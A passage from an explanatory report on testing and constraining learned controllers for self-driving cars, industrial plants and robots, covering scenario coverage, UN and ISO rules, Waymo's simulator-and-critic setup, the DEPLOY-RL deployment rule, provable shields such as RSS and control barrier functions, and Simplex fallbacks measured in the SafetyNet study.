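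Logged driving contains odd events nobody would have thought to write down, but very few crashes. Olleja and colleagues' study used recordings from more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. A search of these recordings for dangerous cut-ins and merges found 685, of which three were crashes.

Automated search looks for dangerous scenarios by running one, recording the shortest time to collision, changing the speeds or distances in a way that should reduce it, and repeating. One group used reinforcement learning to find dangerous pedestrian crossings. Search can find dangerous combinations of conditions that an expert would miss, but only among the variables it is given. It may also produce cases that no driver could survive, or ones that are dangerous only because of a fault in the simulator.

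Testing firms often summarise all this as "coverage". *The Road to Safety*, a blog post from the testing-software company Foretellix, describes starting from a phrase such as "a car cuts in aggressively on a wet road" and generating thousands of variations. The company defines coverage goals as measurable criteria for having adequately tested all relevant behaviours, conditions and edge cases. Engineers can measure what share of a list of scenarios they have tested, but the list may omit relevant ones. Complete coverage of the cut-in grid would mean that all 142,740 runs took place, yet none would include a mattress falling off the other car's roof. Song and colleagues call the number of possible scenarios potentially infinite, so nobody can work out what share of them a test programme has covered.

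Coverage also doesn't measure how often each case occurs on the road. A car that fails 1% of the runs could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how common those cut-ins are. A learned controller that copes with gaps of 20 and 21 metres may still fail at 20.5, because its behaviour can change unexpectedly between the tested points.

### What the standards and the UN rules require

Two international standards cover this kind of testing. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. According to Song and colleagues' summary, manufacturers should test all relevant scenarios, especially the critical ones. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and developers should reduce the risk from both until what remains is acceptable. ISO 34502, from 2022, describes a process for scenario-based safety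 evaluation of automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Neither standard contains a fixed set of runs that every car must pass.

In June 2026 governments agreed on much broader UN rules, which cover systems that do all the driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. They must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the cars after release. The automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's.

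The rules do not define in numbers how good that is. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules rest on a safety case rather than a single performance figure. Japan's representative similarly said, in a session report collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith write in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a system may not rely on learning that modifies it in real time. This requirement matters for predictability because, without it, the system on the road could come to differ from the one the manufacturer tested.

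These rules do not yet bind manufacturers. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that governments adopted identical texts under two agreements, and the two have different legal effects:

- Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others. UN News expected the new regulation to take effect in about a month, but this was wrong. The United Nations (2026) notified members of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. It fails if more than a fifth of them do so, and it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.
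- Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, the vote established a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency, explains that each country then starts its own process to bring all or part of it into national law, and may decide that it cannot.

In September 2026, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157, with its formula for cut-ins, therefore remains the UN rule in force for automated motorway driving.

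Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that China's draft mandatory standard adds uniform test scenarios to the UN approach. If every car takes the same test, buyers and regulators can compare the results, but manufacturers can also tune their systems to it. Tuning isn't necessarily cheating, since a car trained on every cut-in in the official range should handle cut-ins well, but its score is then weak evidence of how it handles anything else. An assessor can draw new values from the same ranges, which catches a system that has memorised particular runs but not one that has learned only those ranges. A safety case is harder to tune to, because no two are alike, but its value depends on how well the assessor can spot what the manufacturer left out.

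### A simulator and an examiner built from the same model

Waymo, a leading self-driving car company, now tests at scale using a system with three main parts. The Driver chooses what the car does, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each of these jobs. It then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted versions, because the large ones are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

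The parts work together in two loops. In the first, Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. In the second, the Critic searches logs of real journeys for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The new version then runs in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked. Waymo releases the new version only after it meets the company's separate release criteria.

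This is efficient, but all three parts could make the same mistakes. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it is clear but the car should turn round or take another route. If the shared model had never learned that fire is dangerous, the Driver would carry on past the flames, the Simulator would show the car unharmed, and the Critic might well rate the manoeuvre as smooth.

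As a hypothetical example, if the Driver mishandles one situation in 1,000, the Critic misses one fault in ten, and their errors are unrelated, then one situation in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If both errors come from the same gap in the shared model, the Critic could miss all of those faults, and the rate would be one in 1,000, the same as without the Critic.

Foretellix compares an AI system that checks its own work to a student grading their own exam. The concern is reasonable, though Foretellix sells rule-based checks and so has an interest in raising it. Waymo has some protection against this problem. Alongside its learned representations, its model produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which ordinary software can check for physical errors. A separate layer in the car also checks the Driver's planned path. Real journeys help too, because the logs record a collision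 or sudden stop regardless of what the model has learned. A near miss that nobody reacted to may leave no such record, and finding it then depends on the Critic.

Waymo writes that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replicate what the system encounters when it is fully in charge. In its description, Waymo gives no figure for how often the Critic misses a fault that a person would have noticed. Outsiders would need that figure most to judge the arrangement.

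### From test results to a decision

However good the simulator, someone still has to decide from thousands of passes and failures whether to deploy the controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule for this decision. Its two cases are industrial plants, where far fewer things vary than on a road. The first is a papermaking line with 18 sensors, which must keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. The second is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark in control engineering that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 kinds of disturbance.

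The method begins with a "contract", a description of the conditions the controller will face and how common each one is. The paper's contract is 70% normal operation and 30% stress, such as noisy sensors or delayed responses. Each simulated run gets a score based on how often the controller broke its limits, how bad the worst moments were and how long it took to recover. A score below 0.8 is a failure, and the controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions in the contract.

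Testing all conditions evenly would waste most of the runs on cases where the result is obvious. DEPLOY-RL looks for the edge between safe and unsafe operation. After each run, it updates an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the score in every condition $x$, together with the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that estimate. The next run takes place where

$$a(x) = -\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

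is largest. The first term favours conditions close to the edge, the second favours those where the estimate is uncertain, and $w(x)$ favours those that are common under the contract. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance.

A small neural network then uses the results to predict the policy's risk, $\hat p$. To find out how far to trust the network, Jang and colleagues apply it to 500 other policies that they have already labelled safe or unsafe using fresh simulated conditions. Its errors on these give a safety margin $q$, large enough that the network understates the risk by more than $q$ for at most about 10% of policies. The decision follows from the two numbers:

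- Deploy if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$.
- Do not deploy if $\hat p > 0.05$.
- Otherwise abstain and use a conventional controller.

Under the method's assumptions, a new policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. That limit applies to all the policies tested, so if the method approved only half of them, up to 20% of the approved policies could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold.

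In the experiments it did much better than that. On average, 4.4% of its approvals were wrong (3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman), compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies. The option to abstain mattered most, and without it wrong approvals rose to 16.4%. The search took about 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 for the alternative that needed the fewest and around 300 for two others.

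The guarantee requires the new policy to come from the same population as the 500 used to set the margin. A plant that trains twenty policies and submits the one with the best simulated score breaks this assumption, and most plants would probably do that. The guarantee also requires separate data for the search, the network and the margin.

The contract must also be accurate. When real conditions differed from it by 10%, wrong approvals rose to 7.2%. At 30%, they reached 19.4%, nearly twice the supposed limit, but regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%. These tests were all simulated, and Jang and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. They recommend also running a new controller in "shadow mode", where it computes actions that have no effect on the plant.

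The method would be hard to transfer to cars. The search works for about five to ten varying conditions, and the simple cut-in has four even without weather, road layout or camera images. A policy can also count as safe even if it fails in 5% of conditions, which may be acceptable when a failure means a damp roll of paper, but not when it means a collision.

The conventional controllers did worse on the same measure. A simple feedback controller had a failure figure of 22.3%, and a more cautious one that plans ahead had 11.2%. When DEPLOY-RL abstains, the plant goes back to a version of the second type with tighter limits. Operators may have good reason to prefer this fallback, since they know from long experience how such controllers fail, but the simulated scores do not show that it is safer.

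## Proofs that a shield blocks unsafe actions

Test results may not carry over to a retrained controller. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a simulator can be accurate for one driving policy and wrong for another, because the new policy may confuse human drivers with odd behavior that nobody thought to model.

With a shield, engineers can leave the learned controller out of the safety argument. If they prove that the shield blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden outcome, whatever the controller proposes, they can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof.

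### A rule for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its simplest example is a 100-litre hot water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve to keep the heating bill low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

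Engineers first write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In the formula below, $G$ means "at every moment" and $X$ means "one second later":

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

The long clause means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching clause, left out here, covers opening.

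The engineers also need a simplified model of the tank. It must include everything the water level could do, but it doesn't have to predict which of these will happen. In the model, up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The model leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rule.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the world chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve setting. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and deletes any in which the world could leave the controller without a move to a remaining state. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The surviving states form a set $W$, from which the controller can keep to the rule forever. If the tank is in state $g$ and the sensor reports $l$, the shield permits only the actions that lead to another state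 in $W$:

$$\text{allowed}(g, l) = \{\,a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\,\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state. The whole game for the tank has 602 states.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and an inflow of 2 litres per second with no outflow would raise the level from 94 litres to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres.

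Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded controller never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some world that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that nobody could then prevent. Neither proof depends on how the controller learned or what its weights are.

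Both proofs assume that the tank behaves as the model allows and that the shield reads the level correctly. The first assumption is explicit in the rules of the game, under which the controller wins if the world does something outside the model. A burst pipe that let in 3 litres per second could therefore flood the room without contradicting the theorem.

In simulated tests on two mazes, a car circling a block, a submarine video game and the tank, the shielded controllers kept to their rules and did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. These environments are small, and in the mazes the shield had an exact model.

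### A safe following distance

For a car, the rule can be a formula for the gap it must leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye devised Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to turn a driver's legal duty of care into such formulas. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but the car cannot always avoid being hit by others, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway.

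Suppose that two cars are travelling in one lane, the following car at speed $v_r$ and the lead car at $v_f$. The lead car may brake at up to $b_{\text{lead}}$. The following car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it might even be accelerating at up to $a$, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\text{own}}$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}} \right]_+ ,$$

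where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance covered before the following car brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking of 8 m/s². During the response time the following car covers $15 + 0.25 = 15.25$ metres and reaches 31 m/s. Then

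$$d_{\min} = 15.25 + \frac{31^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} = 15.25 + 120.125 - 56.25 \approx 79 \text{ metres}.$$

The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until it stops or the gap is safe again. The formula leaves just enough room for this, so each dangerous period ends without a collision and the next one begins from a safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that cars following this rule in a lane don't collide.

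The assumptions about braking account for much of the 79 metres. The table shows the gap the following car would need if one of them were wrong, and the speed at which it could hit the lead car if it had left only 79 metres.

| What differs from the assumptions | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 m | No collision |
| The lead car brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m | 34 km/h |
| The following car manages only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 119 m | 56 km/h |
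| The lead car stops dead | 135 m | 76 km/h |

These are worst cases, in which the following car also speeds up during its response time and then brakes no harder than it has to. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would need a gap of only 30 metres behind a lead car braking at 10 m/s². So a single wrong assumption will often do no harm, but the proof no longer rules out a crash.

The proof has to assume how hard the lead car can brake, because the following car cannot measure it. Assuming very strong brakes makes the proof hold in more cases, but it also makes the following car keep a longer distance. In the extreme case, it would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. Doing so would mean deciding how much performance to give up for a guarantee, which a proof cannot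 determine.

### An operator's requirement for a mobile network

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that somebody can supply the model of the world. This is difficult for a mobile network, where the effect of tilting an antenna varies from site to site. Nikou, Orlić and colleagues at Ericsson built the model from data instead in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021). The RAN, or radio access network, is the part of a mobile network that phones connect to.

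In one tool, a network engineer chooses a logical requirement, such as that coverage must always stay above a certain level. The software translates the requirement into a state machine that accepts only histories that satisfy the requirement. Meanwhile, a learned tilt controller trains on a simulated network, and each step produces a record of the state, the action and the next state. The software sorts the readings into coarse bands and uses the records to estimate where each action leads. It keeps only the quantities that the requirement mentions, so a rule about coverage needs no model of capacity.

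A program called a model checker then searches the possible paths through the model for those that break the requirement. If there are no safe paths, the engineer has to relax the requirement. Otherwise the shield blocks the actions that lead to the unsafe paths. An engineer can therefore learn before deployment that a requirement is impossible to meet, which few of the tests in the previous section could show.

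In the demonstration, the shield reduced the number of unsafe states the network passed through by only about a third, from 994 to 639, while the reward rose by 68%. Nikou and colleagues do not explain the remaining 639. The coarse model may not match the simulator closely enough, or some runs may have started in states that already broke the requirement. The proof covers only the estimated model, and the simulator may also differ from a real city. Ericsson's other "safety shield" compares proposed actions with a baseline's and comes with no proof.

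### Barriers for robots

A robot arm moves through continuous space, so a program cannot list its states one by one. A control barrier function deals with this by assigning each state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot that must stay at least a distance $\delta$ from an obstacle at $x_0$, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, start from

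$$h(x) = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 - \delta^2,$$

and the robot may take an action only if

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a function that grows with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. In a simpler case, $h$ is the distance in metres left before the robot reaches the safety margin, and $\alpha(h) = h$ per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it has 2 metres left, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it has 10 centimetres left. At the margin it may not get any closer. The filter picks the permitted action nearest to the one the learned policy proposed, so it doesn't change actions that are already permitted.

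Guerrier and colleagues trained a policy behind such a filter and ran it on a four-wheeled robot in an arena 1.5 metres across. The policy learned to reach its goal, but when they switched the filter off, the robot drove straight at the obstacle because the policy had never had to learn to avoid it. A second policy, trained while they gradually reduced the filter's influence, did learn to go round the obstacle. A controller trained behind a shield may therefore be more dangerous if the shield fails.

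### Looking ahead, and what it costs

A predictive shield checks where an action could lead over the next few moments. The SARA shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), does this for a robot arm about 167 times a second. Each time, it plans one short step of the intended motion followed by braking to a complete stop. It then calculates everywhere the arm and each part of a nearby person's body could reach in that time, assuming no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

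If the arm could touch a person, its energy must be below a threshold for pain or injury. For a blunt contact, the threshold is 0.49 joules for a hand and 0.11 joules for a face. With an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, which the arm had in one of the tests, this limits its speed to about 0.48 m/s for a hand and 0.23 m/s for a face. The robot takes the step if the plan passes, and otherwise carries out the last stopping motion that did pass. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop, as in the RSS proof.

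With SARA shield, a real robot arm covered 93.7% of the distance that a simulated run without a shield covered in the same time. With an older provable method, which rules out any contact, it covered 55.9%. The difference comes from SARA shield's more detailed model. In simulation, the arm covered 92.6% of the distance with SARA shield, but 82.3% when the shield did not distinguish contact that might trap a hand against a table from contact that would only push it away. The arm was repeating a pick-and-place motion, not following a learned policy, though the proof would apply to either.

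In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) measured how shields affect a learned policy's performance in a much simpler setting. They trained a simulated agent in a small grid maze and then put new obstacles across its usual route. With a basic shield that replaces unsafe moves with a stop, the agent never hit anything but never reached the goal. With a shield that simulated one step ahead, it reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest route. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to under 5%, but computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. An agent retrained in the new maze took 0.72 seconds per step and found the shortest route.

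The basic shield did better in a second test, in which a gate blocked the way until the third step. The agent with the basic shield waited at the gate and then took the shortest route, while agents with the predictive shields took 5% to 6% more steps than necessary. Jin and colleagues attribute this to luck, since a gate that opened later would have kept the agent waiting.

Other experiments differ on whether safety reduces performance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a small simulated drone had to fly a loop, several methods were safe in every run only because they cut the loop short. But *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that in ten trials with a ground robot, a planner with a safety filter completed all ten courses, while the best planner without one completed seven. A collision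 usually ends the task, so a filter that prevents collisions can raise average performance. A firm that requires a shield therefore does not necessarily give up performance for predictability.

### A known limit and unknown behaviour within it

A shield makes a controller "predictable" in only one of the senses buyers may intend, which is that its limits are known. Someone who trusts the RSS proof and its assumptions can work out the smallest gap a car will accept at any speed, but not whether it will follow at 80 metres or 150, or whether it will change lanes.

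A shield can make the behaviour it doesn't block harder to predict. It is often a table that lists permitted actions for thousands of states without giving reasons. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that adding an opaque table to an opaque policy makes the combination hard to predict or trust. They convert the table into small decision trees. In their example, a tree shows that braking is the only permitted action because an obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The trees help an operator understand why the shield intervened, but they don't show what the policy will do when the shield permits several actions. Shields also introduce new failures, such as the system getting stuck or swinging back and forth at the edge of the safe region.

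The limit itself is only as reliable as the model. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. In the filters' model, the drone flew straight at a constant speed, but in the test it sometimes turned towards the robot. In one trial, the robot hit the drone with an established type of filter but avoided it with the paper's own filter, which was designed for such departures from the model.

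A shield depends just as much on its sensors. SARA shield needs a limit on the error in the person's measured position, which a motion-tracking system measured in the experiments. A factory or kitchen may not have a system that accurate. The filtered ground robot occasionally went slightly over its formal safety limit, possibly because of sensor noise or an inaccurate model. It hit nothing because its designers had added a physical margin around the obstacles.

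Somebody also has to be able to write the rule in terms of positions and speeds, which is easy for "keep 79 metres away" but much harder for "don't spill the contents of the bag." *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters that learn limits like the second from camera images. One prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

The same difficulties arise with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function layer to such a model and reports better results on both safety and task success. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) avoided collisions in 82.81% of its tests, an improvement on the same model without guidance. It still collided in about one test in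 six, so using a barrier function does not by itself guarantee safety.

### Shields that learn about their surroundings

One reply to these objections is to let the shield start cautiously and relax as it gathers data. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. If the train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and can count on braking at $b$, it can still stop before the point $e$ when

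$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e.$$

The shield begins with a low value for $b$ because nobody knows exactly how this train responds to its brakes. The train measures its own acceleration as it runs, and the shield raises $b$ when the data justify it. At 20 m/s, the shield must allow 400 metres for stopping if $b$ is 0.5 m/s². If measurements raise $b$ to 0.8 m/s², the shield must allow only 250 metres, so the learned controller can keep the train at that speed for longer.

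Engineers prove in advance that the shield is safe for every value of $b$ it might use, and that better information can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. They also prove that the method for updating $b$ is statistically sound. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, because a run of misleading measurements could still produce a value of $b$ that is too high. It also still depends on assumptions about the general form of the model, here that actual acceleration is a linear function of the command and that measurement noise follows a bell curve, though these assumptions are weaker and easier to check.

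An adaptive shield can also have a much weaker guarantee. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a shield for simulated driving that becomes stricter in dense traffic and as a risk budget runs out. The shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The paper's theorem guarantees only that every action passes a test of estimated risk, provided that an acceptable alternative always exists. It does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision, and some cars still crashed.

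### How close proved shields are to products

RSS comes from a company that sells driving systems, and the paper that proposes it also describes a system designed to obey it. The formula needs little enough computing to run in a production car. Keeping the RSS distance gives a car a proved rule for following other cars, but it doesn't prove that the whole car is safe. The car still has to detect the car ahead and judge its speed, and its brakes have to perform as the formula assumes.

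The network and robot shields described here are further from the market. Ericsson presents its symbolic method as a demonstration for a 2021 research conference. The robot experiments took place in simulators and laboratories. Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield certifiable, meaning they think it could pass an independent assessment, not that it has passed one. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes how SARA shield could track people with cameras and notes that certification would require a limit on the rate of dangerous failures.

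A recent factory trial used simpler protection. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran learned controllers on a working production line at the robot maker Neuromeka, where a two-armed robot with no fence around it inserted and soldered cables in 108 electric motors over about five hours. A neural network detected people and objects in laser-scanner data. The robot slowed down when the network detected something in an outer zone and stopped when it detected something in an inner one. Kim and colleagues used learned controllers only for the steps that vary from one motor to the next and kept an explicit schedule and pre-taught motions for the rest, partly because these are predictable.

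## Fallback controllers in cars

A factory robot can stop at almost any sign of a problem, but stopping a car in a busy motorway lane may cause a crash. If the learned controller can no longer drive safely, something else has to keep driving until the car is somewhere safe.

### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine and hands control to a simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified, if the capable one is about to cause trouble. The design can also be used with controllers that don't involve learning. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software combines a sophisticated new controller with an older one based on the 747's.

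The monitor has to act early. As Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out, it can't simply check whether the next state is safe, because a moving machine has inertia. Suppose that a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the fallback can brake at 6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and another 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes respond. The fallback must then take over at a distance of at least

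$$d = 20 \times (0.1 + 0.2) + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 39 \text{ metres}.$$

A monitor that predicted only 0.1 seconds ahead would not detect the danger until the lorry was 2 metres away. Even if the car started braking immediately, it would hit the lorry at about 70 km/h.

More generally, the monitor works like the water tank's shield and permits a command only if the next state is certain to be in a safe set. Here that set, $R$, contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely, so the fallback always takes over in a state it can handle. The safe-distance formula in the previous section is one way to define the boundary of $R$ for a car following another.

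As with a shield, the argument depends on whether the engineers have worked out $R$ correctly, whether the monitor measures the current state accurately, and whether the fallback performs as they expect. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires the switching logic to guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. A firm that adopts Simplex therefore needs to predict the monitor and the fallback very well, but no longer has to predict a neural network.

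Working out $R$ in advance is often impractical. Mehmood and colleagues note that methods exist for machines with linear equations and limits, but that there is no direct approach for other machines. They propose checking each plan while the machine is running. The learned controller suggests a command, and a second controller adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety. If the monitor can show that the whole sequence is safe, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If it can't, or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. The SARA shield for robot arms uses the same principle with stopping motions.

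With this method even the fallback can be a neural network, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it. Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 aircraft. Two of the aircraft collided when neural networks flew them directly, but with the monitor, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. They prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor is correct and has an accurate model of the machine.

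A monitor could keep a car safe simply by rejecting every new plan, but the car would then stay parked forever. The monitor also has to let a good learned controller drive without interfering.

### Where the car must end up

A backup plan is safe only if it ends somewhere safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast aircraft, which can't stop in the air, could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

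For cars, the end state also depends on who is responsible for the driving. The car industry's automation levels are separate from the telecom ones. At Level 2 a driver supervises constantly, at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over within seconds, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operating domain. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, a Level 2 system must detect failures and return control to the driver, while a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop.

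Returning control to a driver is much cheaper than building a second system that can drive, but the driver takes longer to respond. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs three seconds to react travels 60 metres before braking and another 33 metres before stopping, so the monitor would have to raise the alarm about 93 metres from the lorry instead of 39.

### What SafetyNet measured

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) gives an early measurement of how much a fallback helps a learned driving system. The researchers, at Toyota's Woven Planet, worked on a planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed after other software has located the surrounding road users. They trained a neural network to imitate 300 hours of expert driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, and kept another 80 hours for testing.

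Their fallback layer makes three kinds of check on each path the network proposes:

- The car must be physically able to follow the path, within limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
- The path must not run a red light or stop sign, ignore another vehicle's right of way, or leave the road surface.
- The path must not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users or come too close to them.

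If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates simple paths along the lane, each of which holds a speed, holds a distance or makes an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and uses the remaining path most similar to the network's. The network regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable path.

For the main test, Vitelli and colleagues ran the system in simulations of recorded 25-second scenes. The simulated car could depart from what the human driver had done. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could adjust their speed to avoid a collision. The table gives the number of events per 1,000 simulated miles.

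| Event | What counted | Network alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Less than 5 cm from a road user, obstacle or road boundary | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | No collision, but within 25 cm of a road user, less than 1.5 s from a collision, or less than 1 s behind another road user | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
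| Over-passive driving | More than 5 m/s slower than the human driver had been, and behind the human's position | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The fallback made the car safer and smoother, but the car also fell behind human drivers more often, which Vitelli and colleagues regard as a necessary trade-off. Without the fallback, the network drove poorly, with a simulated collision every 11 miles. With it, there was still a collision about every 217 miles. That would be far too many for a driverless car, even though the definition of a collision includes some near misses.

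More training data reduced the network's collisions only slowly. With the fallback, collisions stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. This is roughly what we would expect from the Simplex argument, since the checks prevent most collisions.

The layer most often intervened because a path left the road surface, touched the predicted position of a moving road user, left too small a gap, needed overly abrupt steering or hit a stationary obstacle. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that the network cut corners and tended to treat large vehicles as if they were ordinary-sized. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic, which the researchers traced to the artificial disturbances they had added in training.

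In one of the failures that got through, the switch to the fallback came too late. The network drove the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, which none of the checks prohibited. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. Each path had passed the layer's checks, but together they had put the car where the fallback couldn't recover properly. A strict Simplex monitor would have refused the earlier path, but only if its model allowed for such a change of speed.

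The simulation also left out failures of perception. It included only the road users that the car's perception software had recorded, so a cyclist the software had missed would not have appeared in the test. On a real road, neither the network nor the checks would take that cyclist into account. The 95% therefore measures only protection against bad planning.

Vitelli and colleagues then drove the system for just over 150 miles in central San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. They don't report how often the safety drivers intervened. The distance is also too short to judge the crash risk well, because even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have a 50% chance of covering 150 miles without a collision.

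The experiment shows that the network is better with a fallback than without one. It does not include the comparison a cautious carmaker would most want, between the combination and a good hand-written planner.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

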